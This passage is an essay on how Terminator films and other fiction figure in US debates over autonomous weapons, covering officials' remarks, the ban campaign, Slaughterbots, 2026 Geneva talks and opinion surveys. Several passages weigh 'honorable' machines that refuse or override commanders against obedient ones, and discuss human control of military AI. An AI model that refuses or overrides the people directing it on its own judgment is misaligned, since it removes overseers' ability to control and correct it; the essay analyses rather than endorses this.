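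At Georgetown University, Selva made almost the opposite complaint. C4ISRNET reported that he compared general AI, which isn't restricted to one kind of task, to the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin in *Terminator 2*. He described it as a self-aware machine that "thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong" and said the military was not interested in having one. The T-1000 is an odd example, because it carries out its mission throughout the film and shows no interest in right and wrong. The description fits Gort or Laumer's Caesar much better. Selva used the name of an obedient machine to reject an honorable one, which suggests that he had taken little more than a label from the film.

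### Work's question about rivals

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States should respond if "our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines make decisions faster than people can, even if the decisions are bad. Even specialists evidently found the film a convenient reference. Scharre quoted Work's question next to one of Selva's remarks in *The Terminator Dilemma*, a set of slides on autonomous weapons.

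Work's stated policy was that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, except where events move faster than people can react. According to NZ Herald, he thought "authoritarian regimes" might like autonomous weapons more than Americans did, because such weapons would concentrate the power to act in a few leaders' hands. The American military, by contrast, relies heavily on its troops' decisions. In effect, he worried that machines would be too obedient. A ruler who remembers how Soviet troops held back in Moscow in 1991 might well prefer weapons that would attack when ordered.

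The exception for speed already covers missile defenses such as Patriot and Phalanx, and it could become very large because it would cover more weapons each time a rival built a faster one. When Work asked about Terminators, he was asking about this pressure to match rivals' speed, and his policy did not resolve it.

After leaving office, he tried to get the films out of the discussion. "We are not talking about Skynets and we're not talking about Terminators", he told a conference (Defense One, 2018). He wanted narrow AI that could choose how to accomplish a task people had given it. In 2019, as Breaking Defense reported, he accused the campaign for a ban of being willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian casualties because of a weapon that might someday exist. He saw more danger in a computer that analyzes intelligence and tells people when to fire, especially when the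 weapons are nuclear missiles, a scenario fairly close to Skynet. A person would still push the button in that case, so a rule requiring human involvement might not help much.

### Ford's case against a ban

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, opened his 2020 paper on "killer robots" by complaining about Skynet clichés. In the text posted by New Paradigms Forum, he argued that popular culture is bad at predicting technology, citing the murderous computer HAL and the cartoon family the Jetsons, whose future world never arrived. If "killer robots" means Skynet, he asked, "who *wouldn't* be opposed to them?"

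In the rest of the paper, Ford argues against a treaty banning autonomous weapons. He first criticizes "meaningful human control". Campaigners and many states favor this standard, which requires people to keep real control over each use of force. Ford thinks control is a matter of degree. A modern fighter pilot makes the final decision to shoot, but relies on software that sorts and interprets data from many sensors, often about aircraft too far away to see. If the display indicates that an enemy is about to fire, the pilot will almost certainly fire first. Ford concludes that the judgment of the people who designed and programmed the system may matter more than control at the moment of firing.

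Enemark worried that pilots in much the same position were forced to trust the machine. Ford's example shows that having a human pull the trigger guarantees less than people might think. But it doesn't establish that the programmers' judgment is an adequate substitute, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had reason to doubt that it was.

Ford also argues that nobody could verify a ban. If a drone has a radio link to its base, inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a person must approve its attacks. They would need to read its software, which governments would not hand over and could change after the inspection. A government could also have a second computer send the approval in place of a person. Ford expects that a treaty without inspections would restrain only scrupulous governments and leave Russia and China free to ignore it. He prefers legal reviews of each new weapon and continued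 work by the group of government experts in Geneva.

Ford's point about software doesn't depend on having seen a film, and a reader could accept it while finding his remarks about Skynet unfair. He uses the films to make the campaigners look unserious, though he ends by saying that he dreads something like Skynet as much as anyone. It is unknown whether the ridicule changed any reader's mind.

In these remarks, Selva, Work and Ford all refer to machines that rebel or kill, and none mentions the Terminator that protects John Connor. Roper compared the Skyborg system to R2-D2, a rare case of a senior official naming a loyal robot. If fiction about loyal machines has influenced American officials, most of the evidence will have to come from remarks that don't name a story.

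### "Machine guardians"

Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode looked for that kind of evidence in "Machine guardians", a 2023 article in *Cooperation and Conflict*. References to the Terminator are central to how people in the West imagine autonomous weapons, but scholars had hardly examined whether the films feature in what the United States tells other governments about regulating such weapons. Watts and Bode compared the first two Terminator films with the written contributions the United States made from 2014 to 2022 to talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

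The researchers identified the kinds of stories about intelligent machines in the films, then read the American documents to see whether the same stories appeared there. This method can reveal a pattern that a search for the word "Terminator" would miss. But it depends on their judgment of what a film or document means, and it is not designed to establish why a document was written as it was.

They found hopeful stories about what they call machine guardians. The American documents presented autonomous weapons as a way to protect people from physical harm, carry out the commands of human decision-makers and use force with superhuman accuracy. The protector in *Terminator 2* does all of this too. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison and calls this character the "Good Terminator", a name it credits to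 Charli Carpenter.

### Two American papers from 2018

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, which United States diplomats submitted in April 2018, is mostly about two of these themes, protection and accuracy. It argues that a robot scouting ahead of a patrol keeps soldiers out of ambushes, and that soldiers who are not under fire can take more time before shooting, which makes them less likely to kill civilians. It also describes a missile under development that should deliver a ten-pound warhead to within a meter of its target, and a system that lets a rifle hit within half an inch at half a mile. The paper ends by asking states to encourage such technology instead of trying to "stigmatize or ban" it.

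The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (August 2018) is mainly about obedience, arguing that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. It adds that defenses such as Phalanx and Patriot strike incoming missiles with "much greater speed and accuracy than a human gunner could achieve manually". The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeats the five humanitarian benefits from the April 2018 paper in nearly the same words and suggests that the Geneva experts begin by cataloging examples.

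The August paper also describes a small example of a machine guardian that Watts and Bode could have used. If an American fighter is about to fly into the ground, an automatic system takes control from the pilot, pulls the aircraft up and gives control back. The system overrides its commander to do what the commander would want, much as Laumer's tank does in "Combat Unit". It is far safer than the tank because it only has to predict that the pilot doesn't want to hit the ground, and hardly any pilot does.

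In other ways, these papers have less in common with *Terminator 2*. The American diplomats insisted that machines "are not intervening moral agents" and that people remain responsible for using them. The papers never treat a machine as a person, whereas the film's protector gradually becomes a character whom audiences mourn. The protector also shoots precisely to avoid killing the people in front of it, while the American weapons are supposed to kill the people they aim at and spare those nearby.

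One passage in the August paper recalls "The Last Command" instead. It explains that even an attack on an approved target could count as unintended if the two sides had agreed to a cease-fire after the approval. The diplomats, however, said the directive followed a working group's review of past experience with autonomy in weapons, and they linked its training requirements to studies of accidents such as Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft. Their account supports Patriot's influence on the policy more firmly than any resemblance between a safeguard and a story supports fiction's.

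### Would the papers differ without the films?

The United States could easily have made the same three claims if *The Terminator* had never been made. Armies want their soldiers to survive, their orders to take effect and their weapons to hit the target. A government arguing against a ban at a conference on humanitarian law will also want to show that its weapons spare civilians. Lawfare contrasts the American position, which it says rested on concrete examples of technology that had protected civilians, with the British one, which rested on doubt that lethal autonomous weapons would ever exist. Officials from both countries had presumably seen the same films, so the films probably don't explain the difference.

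Some of the arguments are also older than the films. A favorite American example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which survived hundreds of sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down in 1972, twelve years before the first Terminator film. The example is a better argument for precision than for autonomy, since a person has to point the laser. In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted that computers and automated fire control would help target enemy forces almost instantly. He was confident that Americans would welcome technology to "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

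Much of *Terminator 2* is also absent from the American papers. Its heroes destroy a laboratory so that nobody can invent Skynet, and the protector insists on its own destruction for the same reason. A delegate guided by the film would probably have voted for a ban. An official could still have borrowed the idea of the guardian and ignored the rest of the plot, as people often do with films, but such borrowing would be difficult to distinguish from coincidence.

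Researchers could look for the three themes in American papers about guided bombs or cruise missiles, which have no comparably famous film character. If the themes were as common there, as I expect from the Vietnam examples, their presence in the Geneva papers would be weak evidence of the Terminator's influence. Early drafts of the papers would be even more useful than this comparison.

Watts and Bode's main conclusion is that the Terminator films can serve both sides, which does not require a causal claim. Earlier writers had mostly treated the franchise as a resource for opponents of autonomous weapons. If audiences remember the protector as well as the killer, a campaigner who mentions the Terminator cannot control which one comes to mind. An official can also promise a precise and obedient machine and rely on listeners to picture one, without naming the film. This is plausibly what Neumann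 and Nexon call an enabling effect.

Listeners would still have to make the connection, and the American documents cannot show whether the diplomats in Geneva did. Bode and colleagues warn that other audiences may not interpret a story as scholars do. After surveying the public in four countries, they suggested that the popular image of the Terminator might be less influential than many people assume.

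### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came into dispute over whether military AI should simply obey. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the country might someday need such weapons but said current models were not reliable enough for them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

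Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) connects the dispute to a January memo in which the Pentagon called for "Military AI Dominance". The organization says the memo apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva that week to push back. The public text of Directive 3000.09 still contains the requirement, so the memo's practical effect is uncertain.

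Amodei's objection was about reliability, and the Pentagon's was about who decides how the military uses what it buys. Neither side was asking for a weapon with a conscience. But the two questions are hard to separate with AI models, because a company can train a model to decline certain requests. A general would see a model that refused to select human targets as disobedient, even if its maker thought the refusal honorable. The general could reasonably ask why a private company should set the model's ethical rules, though a person targeted by an unlawful order might be glad that someone had set them. Trump's order of June 2026, which included provisions against companies disabling or secretly altering military systems, favored the commander's position.

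The dispute was about contracts, law and the state of the technology, though either party could have used Laumer's stories about tanks that reject tampered orders to support its case.

### Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI twice in the autumn of 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) covers China's account of the talks. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

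Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety and keep the technology under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him, with "SI" standing for super intelligence.

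Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Taken literally, this covers every shot by every weapon that uses the technology. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the last version, a president could order an invasion and let drones choose every target. Both narrower versions would allow almost any autonomous weapon now in service, including Phalanx, which shoots down missiles by itself.

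"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". In their August 2018 paper, American diplomats had objected to making human control the standard, partly because an operator may control every part of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex. This objection applies even more strongly to involvement, since an operator who presses the button without thinking is still involved. In November 2024, Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had reached a narrower but clearer understanding with Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

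Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the new understanding would work. Until one does, it is unclear whether any existing weapon would have to change.

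## The campaign for a ban and the argument over "killer robots"

In the campaign's early history, humanitarian organizations avoided the subject of autonomous weapons for years because it sounded like science fiction. This casts doubt on what Christopher Ford's complaint about Skynet clichés implies, that campaigners got their fears from films or at least exploit them.

### How the campaign began

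Noel Sharkey, a critic of Arkin's design, was warning about autonomous weapons in the British press by 2007. In 2009 he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers that included Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Charli Carpenter points out in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) that the committee's mission statement did not mention science fiction. Sharkey's stated worry was that robots could not tell combatants from civilians.

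The committee asked humanitarian disarmament groups for help, but they refused. Campaigners in this field had recently won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions and had a reputation to protect. Carpenter reports that the groups feared people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears. The first such group to make a statement on the subject conceded in it that some people "may dismiss" military robots as fiction, but insisted that the robots were coming closer.

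Article 36, a small British organization that specializes in weapons law, was the first group to call for a ban. It compared autonomous weapons with existing munitions that use sensors to find a target, and argued that a weapon set off by its victim's presence can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians. The same is true of landmines, and fear of them doesn't depend on films.

Human Rights Watch joined the calls for a ban on November 19, 2012, when it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The report argued that such weapons should be banned before they existed, mainly because they would be unable to follow the laws of war and nobody could fairly be held responsible for their mistakes. Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09 two days later, too soon for the report to have prompted it. *Losing Humanity* also anticipated Robert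 Work's worry about machines that obey too well, warning that a dictator's robots would obey orders to fire on the people, which soldiers sometimes refuse.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, led by Human Rights Watch, launched publicly in London in April 2013. By Carpenter's count, this was six years after scientists first raised the alarm. Fiction was probably not the only reason for the delay, since the weapons were mostly hypothetical and the groups had other work to do. But the groups' fear of ridicule is among the better-documented effects of science fiction on this debate, and a document from the time contains some evidence of it. This fear influenced what organizations did and worked against a ban by keeping likely supporters away.

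### Choosing the name

The phrase "killer robots" does not come from any one story. Before the campaign took the name, Sparrow had used the phrase as the title of his 2007 article on responsibility, and journalists had compared military robots to the Terminator and the machines of *Battlestar Galactica*. So the name can't have started these comparisons, though it may have encouraged them.

Campaigners adopted the name "killer robots" partly because they expected comparisons with science fiction whatever they called themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament work, told Carpenter that they had learned from Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*, that "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought audiences would already have science fiction in mind, so a speaker did best to mention it briefly and move on to real weapons. The tactic makes sense,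 although Garlasco used a fictional character to explain why fiction had not influenced the campaign. Campaigners also told Carpenter that ordinary people understand "killer robots" at once. With diplomats and military lawyers, they said "fully autonomous weapons" and talked about proportionality and meaningful human control.

The campaign also chose its images with care. Its logo showed gears and crosshairs instead of a metal skull. Its mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot named David Wreckham, meant to show that the campaign had nothing against robots in general. The campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, told Carpenter, "we love robots. Just don't weaponize them." David Wreckham was on the side of people without being a weapon, which is a different ideal from a Bolo or the protector in *Terminator 2*.

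The name "killer robots" has drawbacks. "Robot" suggests a body with arms and legs, while most of the weapons at issue are drones, missiles and turrets. "Killer" makes the machine sound like the culprit, although the campaign wants to hold commanders responsible. The name seems to have attracted press coverage, as Carpenter observed, but experiments have found little sign that it changes opinion. Reuters and the Associated Press still used it in their headlines about the Geneva meeting of November 2026.

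### Who mentions the Terminator?

In 2014, Carpenter argued against four "myths": that campaigners were reacting to Hollywood hype, that their choice of name got the issue into the media, that they built their case on film metaphors, and that Terminator references were scaring the public. She used a survey to address the last myth, and documents, interviews and her own observations at meetings to address the other three.

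At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, delegates from 87 countries spoke. No campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction favored the weapons and wanted to dismiss the campaign's arguments as hype. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons, which Carpenter took as a dig at the campaigners. Arkin, who also spoke, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype".

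Journalists used the films more freely. The *Wall Street Journal* announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots at the UN, over a still from *RoboCop*. Reuters ran a similar headline with a picture from *The Terminator*, and other outlets used Cylons, the machine enemies in *Battlestar Galactica*. Some campaigners' opinion pieces appeared under headlines about films, but editors usually choose headlines, and several of the writers told Carpenter that the headlines had dismayed them.

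This defense has some gaps. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, posted a satirical Terminator video on the blog Lawfare during a legal debate about autonomous weapons. Carpenter, who wrote about the video on Duck of Minerva, stressed that Malinowski made it in a personal capacity. That explanation does not cover two pieces by Wareham in the reference list of Carpenter's 2016 study. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's own website in February 2014, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" appeared on the Human Rights Watch site a week before the Geneva meeting, so no newspaper editor chose their titles. It seems fairer to say that campaigners kept films out of their legal arguments but used them for publicity when a film suited their message.

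The 2014 remake of *RoboCop* was useful to campaigners for a ban. Its hero is a wounded policeman whom a company has rebuilt as a machine. In combat, the software takes over and makes him believe that he is making the decisions. The film illustrates a problem that Enemark and Ford both raised about fighter pilots, who can have less control than they appear to.

Carpenter concluded from her interviews and observations for the 2016 study that fiction did not drive campaigners in the way their critics assumed. They had come to the issue through robotics, philosophy or earlier work on landmines, and they treated the films as a public relations problem. Her observations of meetings did not depend on anyone's memory. The interviews are weaker evidence, because critics had already accused the campaigners of "Hollywood paranoia", which gave them good reason to play the films down. Neither method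 could detect whether films seen in childhood had influenced the campaigners. But critics who say that the films created the campaign have offered little evidence beyond its name.

Carpenter also suggested that science fiction may have a social use among specialists. Jokes about robots ease tension and remind opponents that they watch the same television. Project Ploughshares' *The ‘Black Mirror’ spectre and autonomous weapons* describes one such joke at the Geneva talks. A delegate said "spectre" when he meant "spectrum", and everyone laughed when the chair replied that the spectre hanging over the room was *Black Mirror*, the British series about technology going wrong. The joke probably didn't change anyone's position, but humor may help diplomats who have to agree on a text by consensus.

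### *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 supporters of a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a science fiction film about eight minutes long. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the campaign showed it to diplomats in Geneva that month.

The film opens with an executive on a stage, presenting a new drone in the style of a phone launch. The drone fits in his palm and carries cameras, face recognition and a few grams of explosive. He throws it into the air, and it flies across the stage and blows a hole in a dummy's forehead. He tells the audience that a planeload of these drones could kill half a city, the bad half, without risk to the buyer's own soldiers. News reports then describe an attack on the US Capitol in which drones killed senators from only one party. Later, swarms attack universities and kill students who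 had shared a video about corruption. The authorities can't find out who sent them. At the end, Russell appears as himself and explains that the technology already exists in separate pieces.

None of these drones malfunctions or rebels. Each one finds and kills its assigned target, and bystanders are mostly unharmed. The executive is in effect selling Watts and Bode's machine guardians, and his drones give a murderer the same protection, obedience and superhuman accuracy.

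The drones in *Slaughterbots* obey the attackers, who would also control any off switch, so the feature that might reassure a viewer afraid of Skynet would not protect the victims. They would need either honorable machines, which would refuse to kill a student for sharing a video, or a way to keep obedient ones from people who would misuse them. Arkin's governor could in principle make a drone refuse, but a murderer would leave it out. The film is therefore an argument for controlling who can buy the weapons, which a treaty might do.

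It also fits awkwardly with the campaign's legal case. Sharkey and Human Rights Watch had objected that machines could not tell one kind of person from another, but these drones can distinguish a student who shared a video from one who did not. As the technology improves, objections based on incompetence become weaker and those based on misuse become stronger, because a weapon that can reliably pick out lawful targets can probably pick out dissidents as well.

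Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the scenario was far-fetched. He doubted that governments would mass-produce weapons for killing civilians, that terrorists could get thousands of them, or that a treaty would restrain terrorists. He also noted that even chicken wire would stop a small drone. Russell and three colleagues answered that arms manufacturers were already working on swarms, and that people cannot live their whole lives behind wire. They also pointed to the ban on chemical weapons, which has made the weapons much harder to buy, though it has not made attacks impossible.

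The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence that Scharre was too confident about chicken wire as a defense. Both armies hang nets over roads to catch small drones, and the nets help, but drones still cause a large share of the casualties. Human pilots steer most of these drones, so the war does not show that anyone could carry out the film's attacks.

Millions of people have watched *Slaughterbots*, and the institute released a sequel in 2021. Audience figures cannot show whether the film changed anyone's mind, and many of the diplomats in Geneva already supported a ban. Its makers held their view of autonomous weapons before they commissioned a story to express it, so in their case the view influenced the fiction.

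### Whom the Terminator helps

Some critics think the films have made the public irrationally afraid. A *Forbes* columnist accused the campaign of scaremongering two months before it launched, and an NBC News writer asked whether hysteria might hold back technology that could save lives. Inkstick's *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI* argues that advocacy such as the campaign's has spread Hollywood's image of killer robots through the debate, even at the international level. The article contrasts that image with the military's actual uses of AI at the time, such as sorting through hours of drone footage and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. That contrast was fair when the article appeared but is much less accurate now.

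Scharre writes in his book that he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons" (quoted by the Estonian defense think tank ICDS, 2018). He wonders how the debate would differ if James Cameron had never made the films, and whether we would fear such weapons at all.

Scharre has taken part in the debate for years, which gives his impression some value, but it is still an impression of what has influenced other people. His question is also hard to answer because removing Cameron's films would leave *R.U.R.*, the Berserkers and HAL in place. The campaign against landmines is a rough comparison. It won a treaty in 1997 against a weapon that kills without anyone choosing the victim, and it did so without a famous film villain. People can evidently come to loathe such a weapon by learning what it does. Removing Cameron's films would also remove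 the protector in *Terminator 2*, so people might trust military robots less as well as fear them less.

Several AI researchers who support a ban dislike the Terminator image as much as the campaign's critics do. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who organized open letters against autonomous weapons, has often said that he worries about much simpler machines, which armies could have within a few years. On this view, the films make the danger seem decades away by presenting it as a conscious android, which lets the public relax and lets governments call a treaty premature.

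In a related complaint, the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares notes in an article that people who favor autonomous weapons often deride *The Terminator*, and argues that the film doesn't help people who want to preserve human control either. Campaigners want to ask how far an operator relies on data that a computer has selected. An opponent can avoid the question with the kind of ridicule Ford used, replying that machines are not about to take over the world, which the campaigners never claimed.

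The group still sees a use for fiction. It thinks campaigners should imagine future wars as armies do, with more attention to the people who live through them than to the weapons. Its example is "Metalhead", an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a robot dog hunts a woman across a moor. The example is a good one because the dog is probably following someone's old orders. It was guarding a warehouse when the woman and her companions broke in. Like Laumer's Bolo in "The Night of the Trolls", it treats everyone without permission as an intruder, and no one is left to call it off. The article also quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud's warning that science fiction encourages people to think its suggestions are based on science.

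Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, argues that both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons misread fiction by taking it literally. Her argument appears in "Autonomous Weapons in Fiction and the Fiction of Autonomous Weapons", a chapter in the volume edited by Bächle and Bareis. Robot stories are usually about something other than robots. *R.U.R.*, for example, is at least as much about factory owners and the workers they regard as equipment as it is about robots. Someone who reads it as a forecast, whether to warn of a revolt or to ridicule the idea, will miss its portrayal of the people who ordered the robots.

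This is hard to dispute as a point about literature, and it suits Laumer's "The Last Command", which some readers take to be about neglected veterans. It matters less for the question of influence, because a general who bases a decision on a misreading of *Terminator 2* has still been influenced by the film. Some fiction is also meant literally. Russell ended *Slaughterbots* by telling viewers that the technology was real, and the armed forces that commission stories about future wars want them to be plausible.

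### The claim that fiction distorts the law

Some American legal scholars extend the critics' complaint from weapons to AI policy as a whole. They argue that films and television have for decades shown computers and robots that disobey, malfunction or try to exterminate humanity. Social science research indicates that such stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. Frightened people then favor drastic measures, such as a pause in development or a federal agency that licenses advanced models. But a moratorium may be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing may discourage new companies. The scholars conclude that lawmakers should correct for the influence of fiction before they decide.

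This argument has some merit, since people judge a danger to be more likely when they can easily picture it, and almost everyone can picture a robot uprising. But a film may make viewers more nervous without affecting what legislators do. Many proposals for a pause have also come from AI researchers who give technical reasons, and whether those reasons are sound doesn't depend on what the researchers watched as children.

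Lawmakers who correct for fiction's influence would also have to allow for characters who might make people too trusting, such as Data, R2-D2 and the Bolos. Allowing only for Skynet would create a new bias. The preference for existing arrangements can also work for or against regulation, because where there are no rules it protects their absence. Finally, nobody can say how large the correction should be. Without an estimate of how much fear comes from films, lawmakers can easily use "accounting for" fiction as a reason to discount any fear they find inconvenient.

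The legal argument fits poorly with governments' positions on autonomous weapons in particular. About a hundred governments favor binding rules, and the main opponents include the United States, where the Terminator films come from. If the films were distorting policy toward prohibition, one might expect to see the effect there first.

### Geneva in November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using this rule to hold the majority hostage. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that appeal two years later, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the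 Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

Negotiators had a draft known as the rolling text. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that identify, select and engage targets. The phrase combines "judgment", the preferred term in American policy, with "control", the campaigners' term. The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss the deadline.

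The seventh review conference opened on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

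*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed and fits the agencies' reports. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define, and during the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions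 and restrictions were gone.

The final agreement commits states to spend up to two more years working on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Max Tegmark, whose institute made *Slaughterbots*, complained that states had agreed only to a fourteenth year of talks.

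Films probably had little to do with this result. The opposing governments make these weapons and want to develop them without restrictions. Mathis (2026), in *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*, adds that American officials have a possible war with China in mind. Even if the public in every other country had supported a ban because of the Terminator films, the consensus rule would have let Russia keep "negotiate" out of the text. Public opinion might matter more if supporters take the talks outside the CCW. Campaigners got their treaties on landmines and cluster munitions that way, without the United States or Russia. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that the choice of forum was less important than starting negotiations, and some former military officials now say states should consider a separate process. Such a treaty would not bind the countries that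 stay out, though it might make the weapons harder to sell or to defend in public.

### What campaigners now fear

Journalists still refer to the films. Three days into the conference, Mathis wrote that the "stuff of science fiction films" had become reality. The campaign's own material has moved further from the themes of films about robot uprisings. The Stop Killer Robots website has pages on racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation", by which it means technology that reduces people's value. In a February press release, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited documented harms from military AI in Gaza and Ukraine. The campaign is also concerned about software that recommends targets to people, as Lavender reportedly did, although such software is not itself an autonomous weapon.

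The Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. A commander with good intentions could send out an obedient weapon with a general description of a target and learn afterward what had matched it. In *Slaughterbots*, by contrast, the attackers know exactly whom they are killing. The Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as already a reality, while Mathis reports that the AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza have remained under human control. Part of the disagreement is over which weapons count as autonomous, as with the Russian drone that hit the gas station.

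The objection about dehumanization would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. If it is wrong to let software decide who lives and who dies, better sensors and perfect obedience do not make it right. A reader who admires the Bolos may feel that a wise and honorable machine would be different because it would understand what it was doing, but nobody is offering armies such a machine.

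This helps explain why the campaign wants negotiators to consider a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, known as anti-personnel systems. The Geneva experts have not been discussing such a ban. The American directive already makes a similar distinction in one of its exemptions from senior review. Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy all attack objects, so the ban could leave them in service. It would cover a drone that searches for people, even if the drone followed its orders exactly.

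## Experiments and surveys in the United States

Researchers can test whether talk of killer robots frightens the public more easily than they can test what influenced a diplomat, because they can change the words or the story that some people see and keep everything else the same. Most participants in these tests have been Americans. Their opinions change a great deal with what researchers tell them about a weapon's accuracy, but hardly at all with its name.

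### Carpenter's 2013 poll

In 2013 Carpenter added questions about autonomous weapons to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, a sample that resembled the population in age, race, income, education and politics. She reported the results in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* Of those surveyed, 55% opposed the weapons, 26% supported them and 18% were not sure. Nearly 40% were strongly opposed, while 10% were strongly in favor, and 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Five years later, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* put American opposition at 52%.

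Opposition was strongest on the far right and the far left. It was also stronger among people with military ties than among the general public, and strongest of all among active-duty troops. The active-duty result deserves little weight, since a representative sample of 1,000 adults would normally include only about five active-duty troops.

Carpenter also invited people to explain their answers. Opponents most often wrote that a machine could not judge a situation as well as a person. Many wrote about accountability, empathy or the risk of error, and a fair number called the idea frightening or repulsive. One undecided person thought it sounded like "too much room for error. Or the terminator in real life." Few others mentioned science fiction, which is some evidence against the films' influence, but such self-reports are unreliable.

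Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that almost nobody in the survey saw autonomous weapons as a way to reduce war crimes against foreign civilians, which is Arkin's main argument for them. The supporters were thinking of something like an obedient machine that guards its own side, and hardly any imagined an honorable one.

To test the effect of names, Carpenter described the weapons to half of the sample in dry military language and to the other half as "lethal robots". In the question about the ban campaign, she used "autonomous weapons" for half and "killer robots" for the other half. The differences were tiny and within the survey's margin of error. The campaign's own phrase, "killer robots", did not change support for the campaign. The survey did not test whether it would change opinions of the weapons, because the phrase appeared only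 in the question about the campaign.

A reader of Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva suggested that the label might make the issue seem silly, the opposite of what critics feared. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities. But an average cannot fully separate them, because if the label frightened some people and amused about as many others, the effects would cancel out and look the same as no effect.

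### Film questions before or after

In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a fuller experiment in *International Studies Quarterly*. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterward. The first half were therefore primed, meaning that they had films on their minds when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also called the weapons "killer robots" in the questions for some people but not for others.

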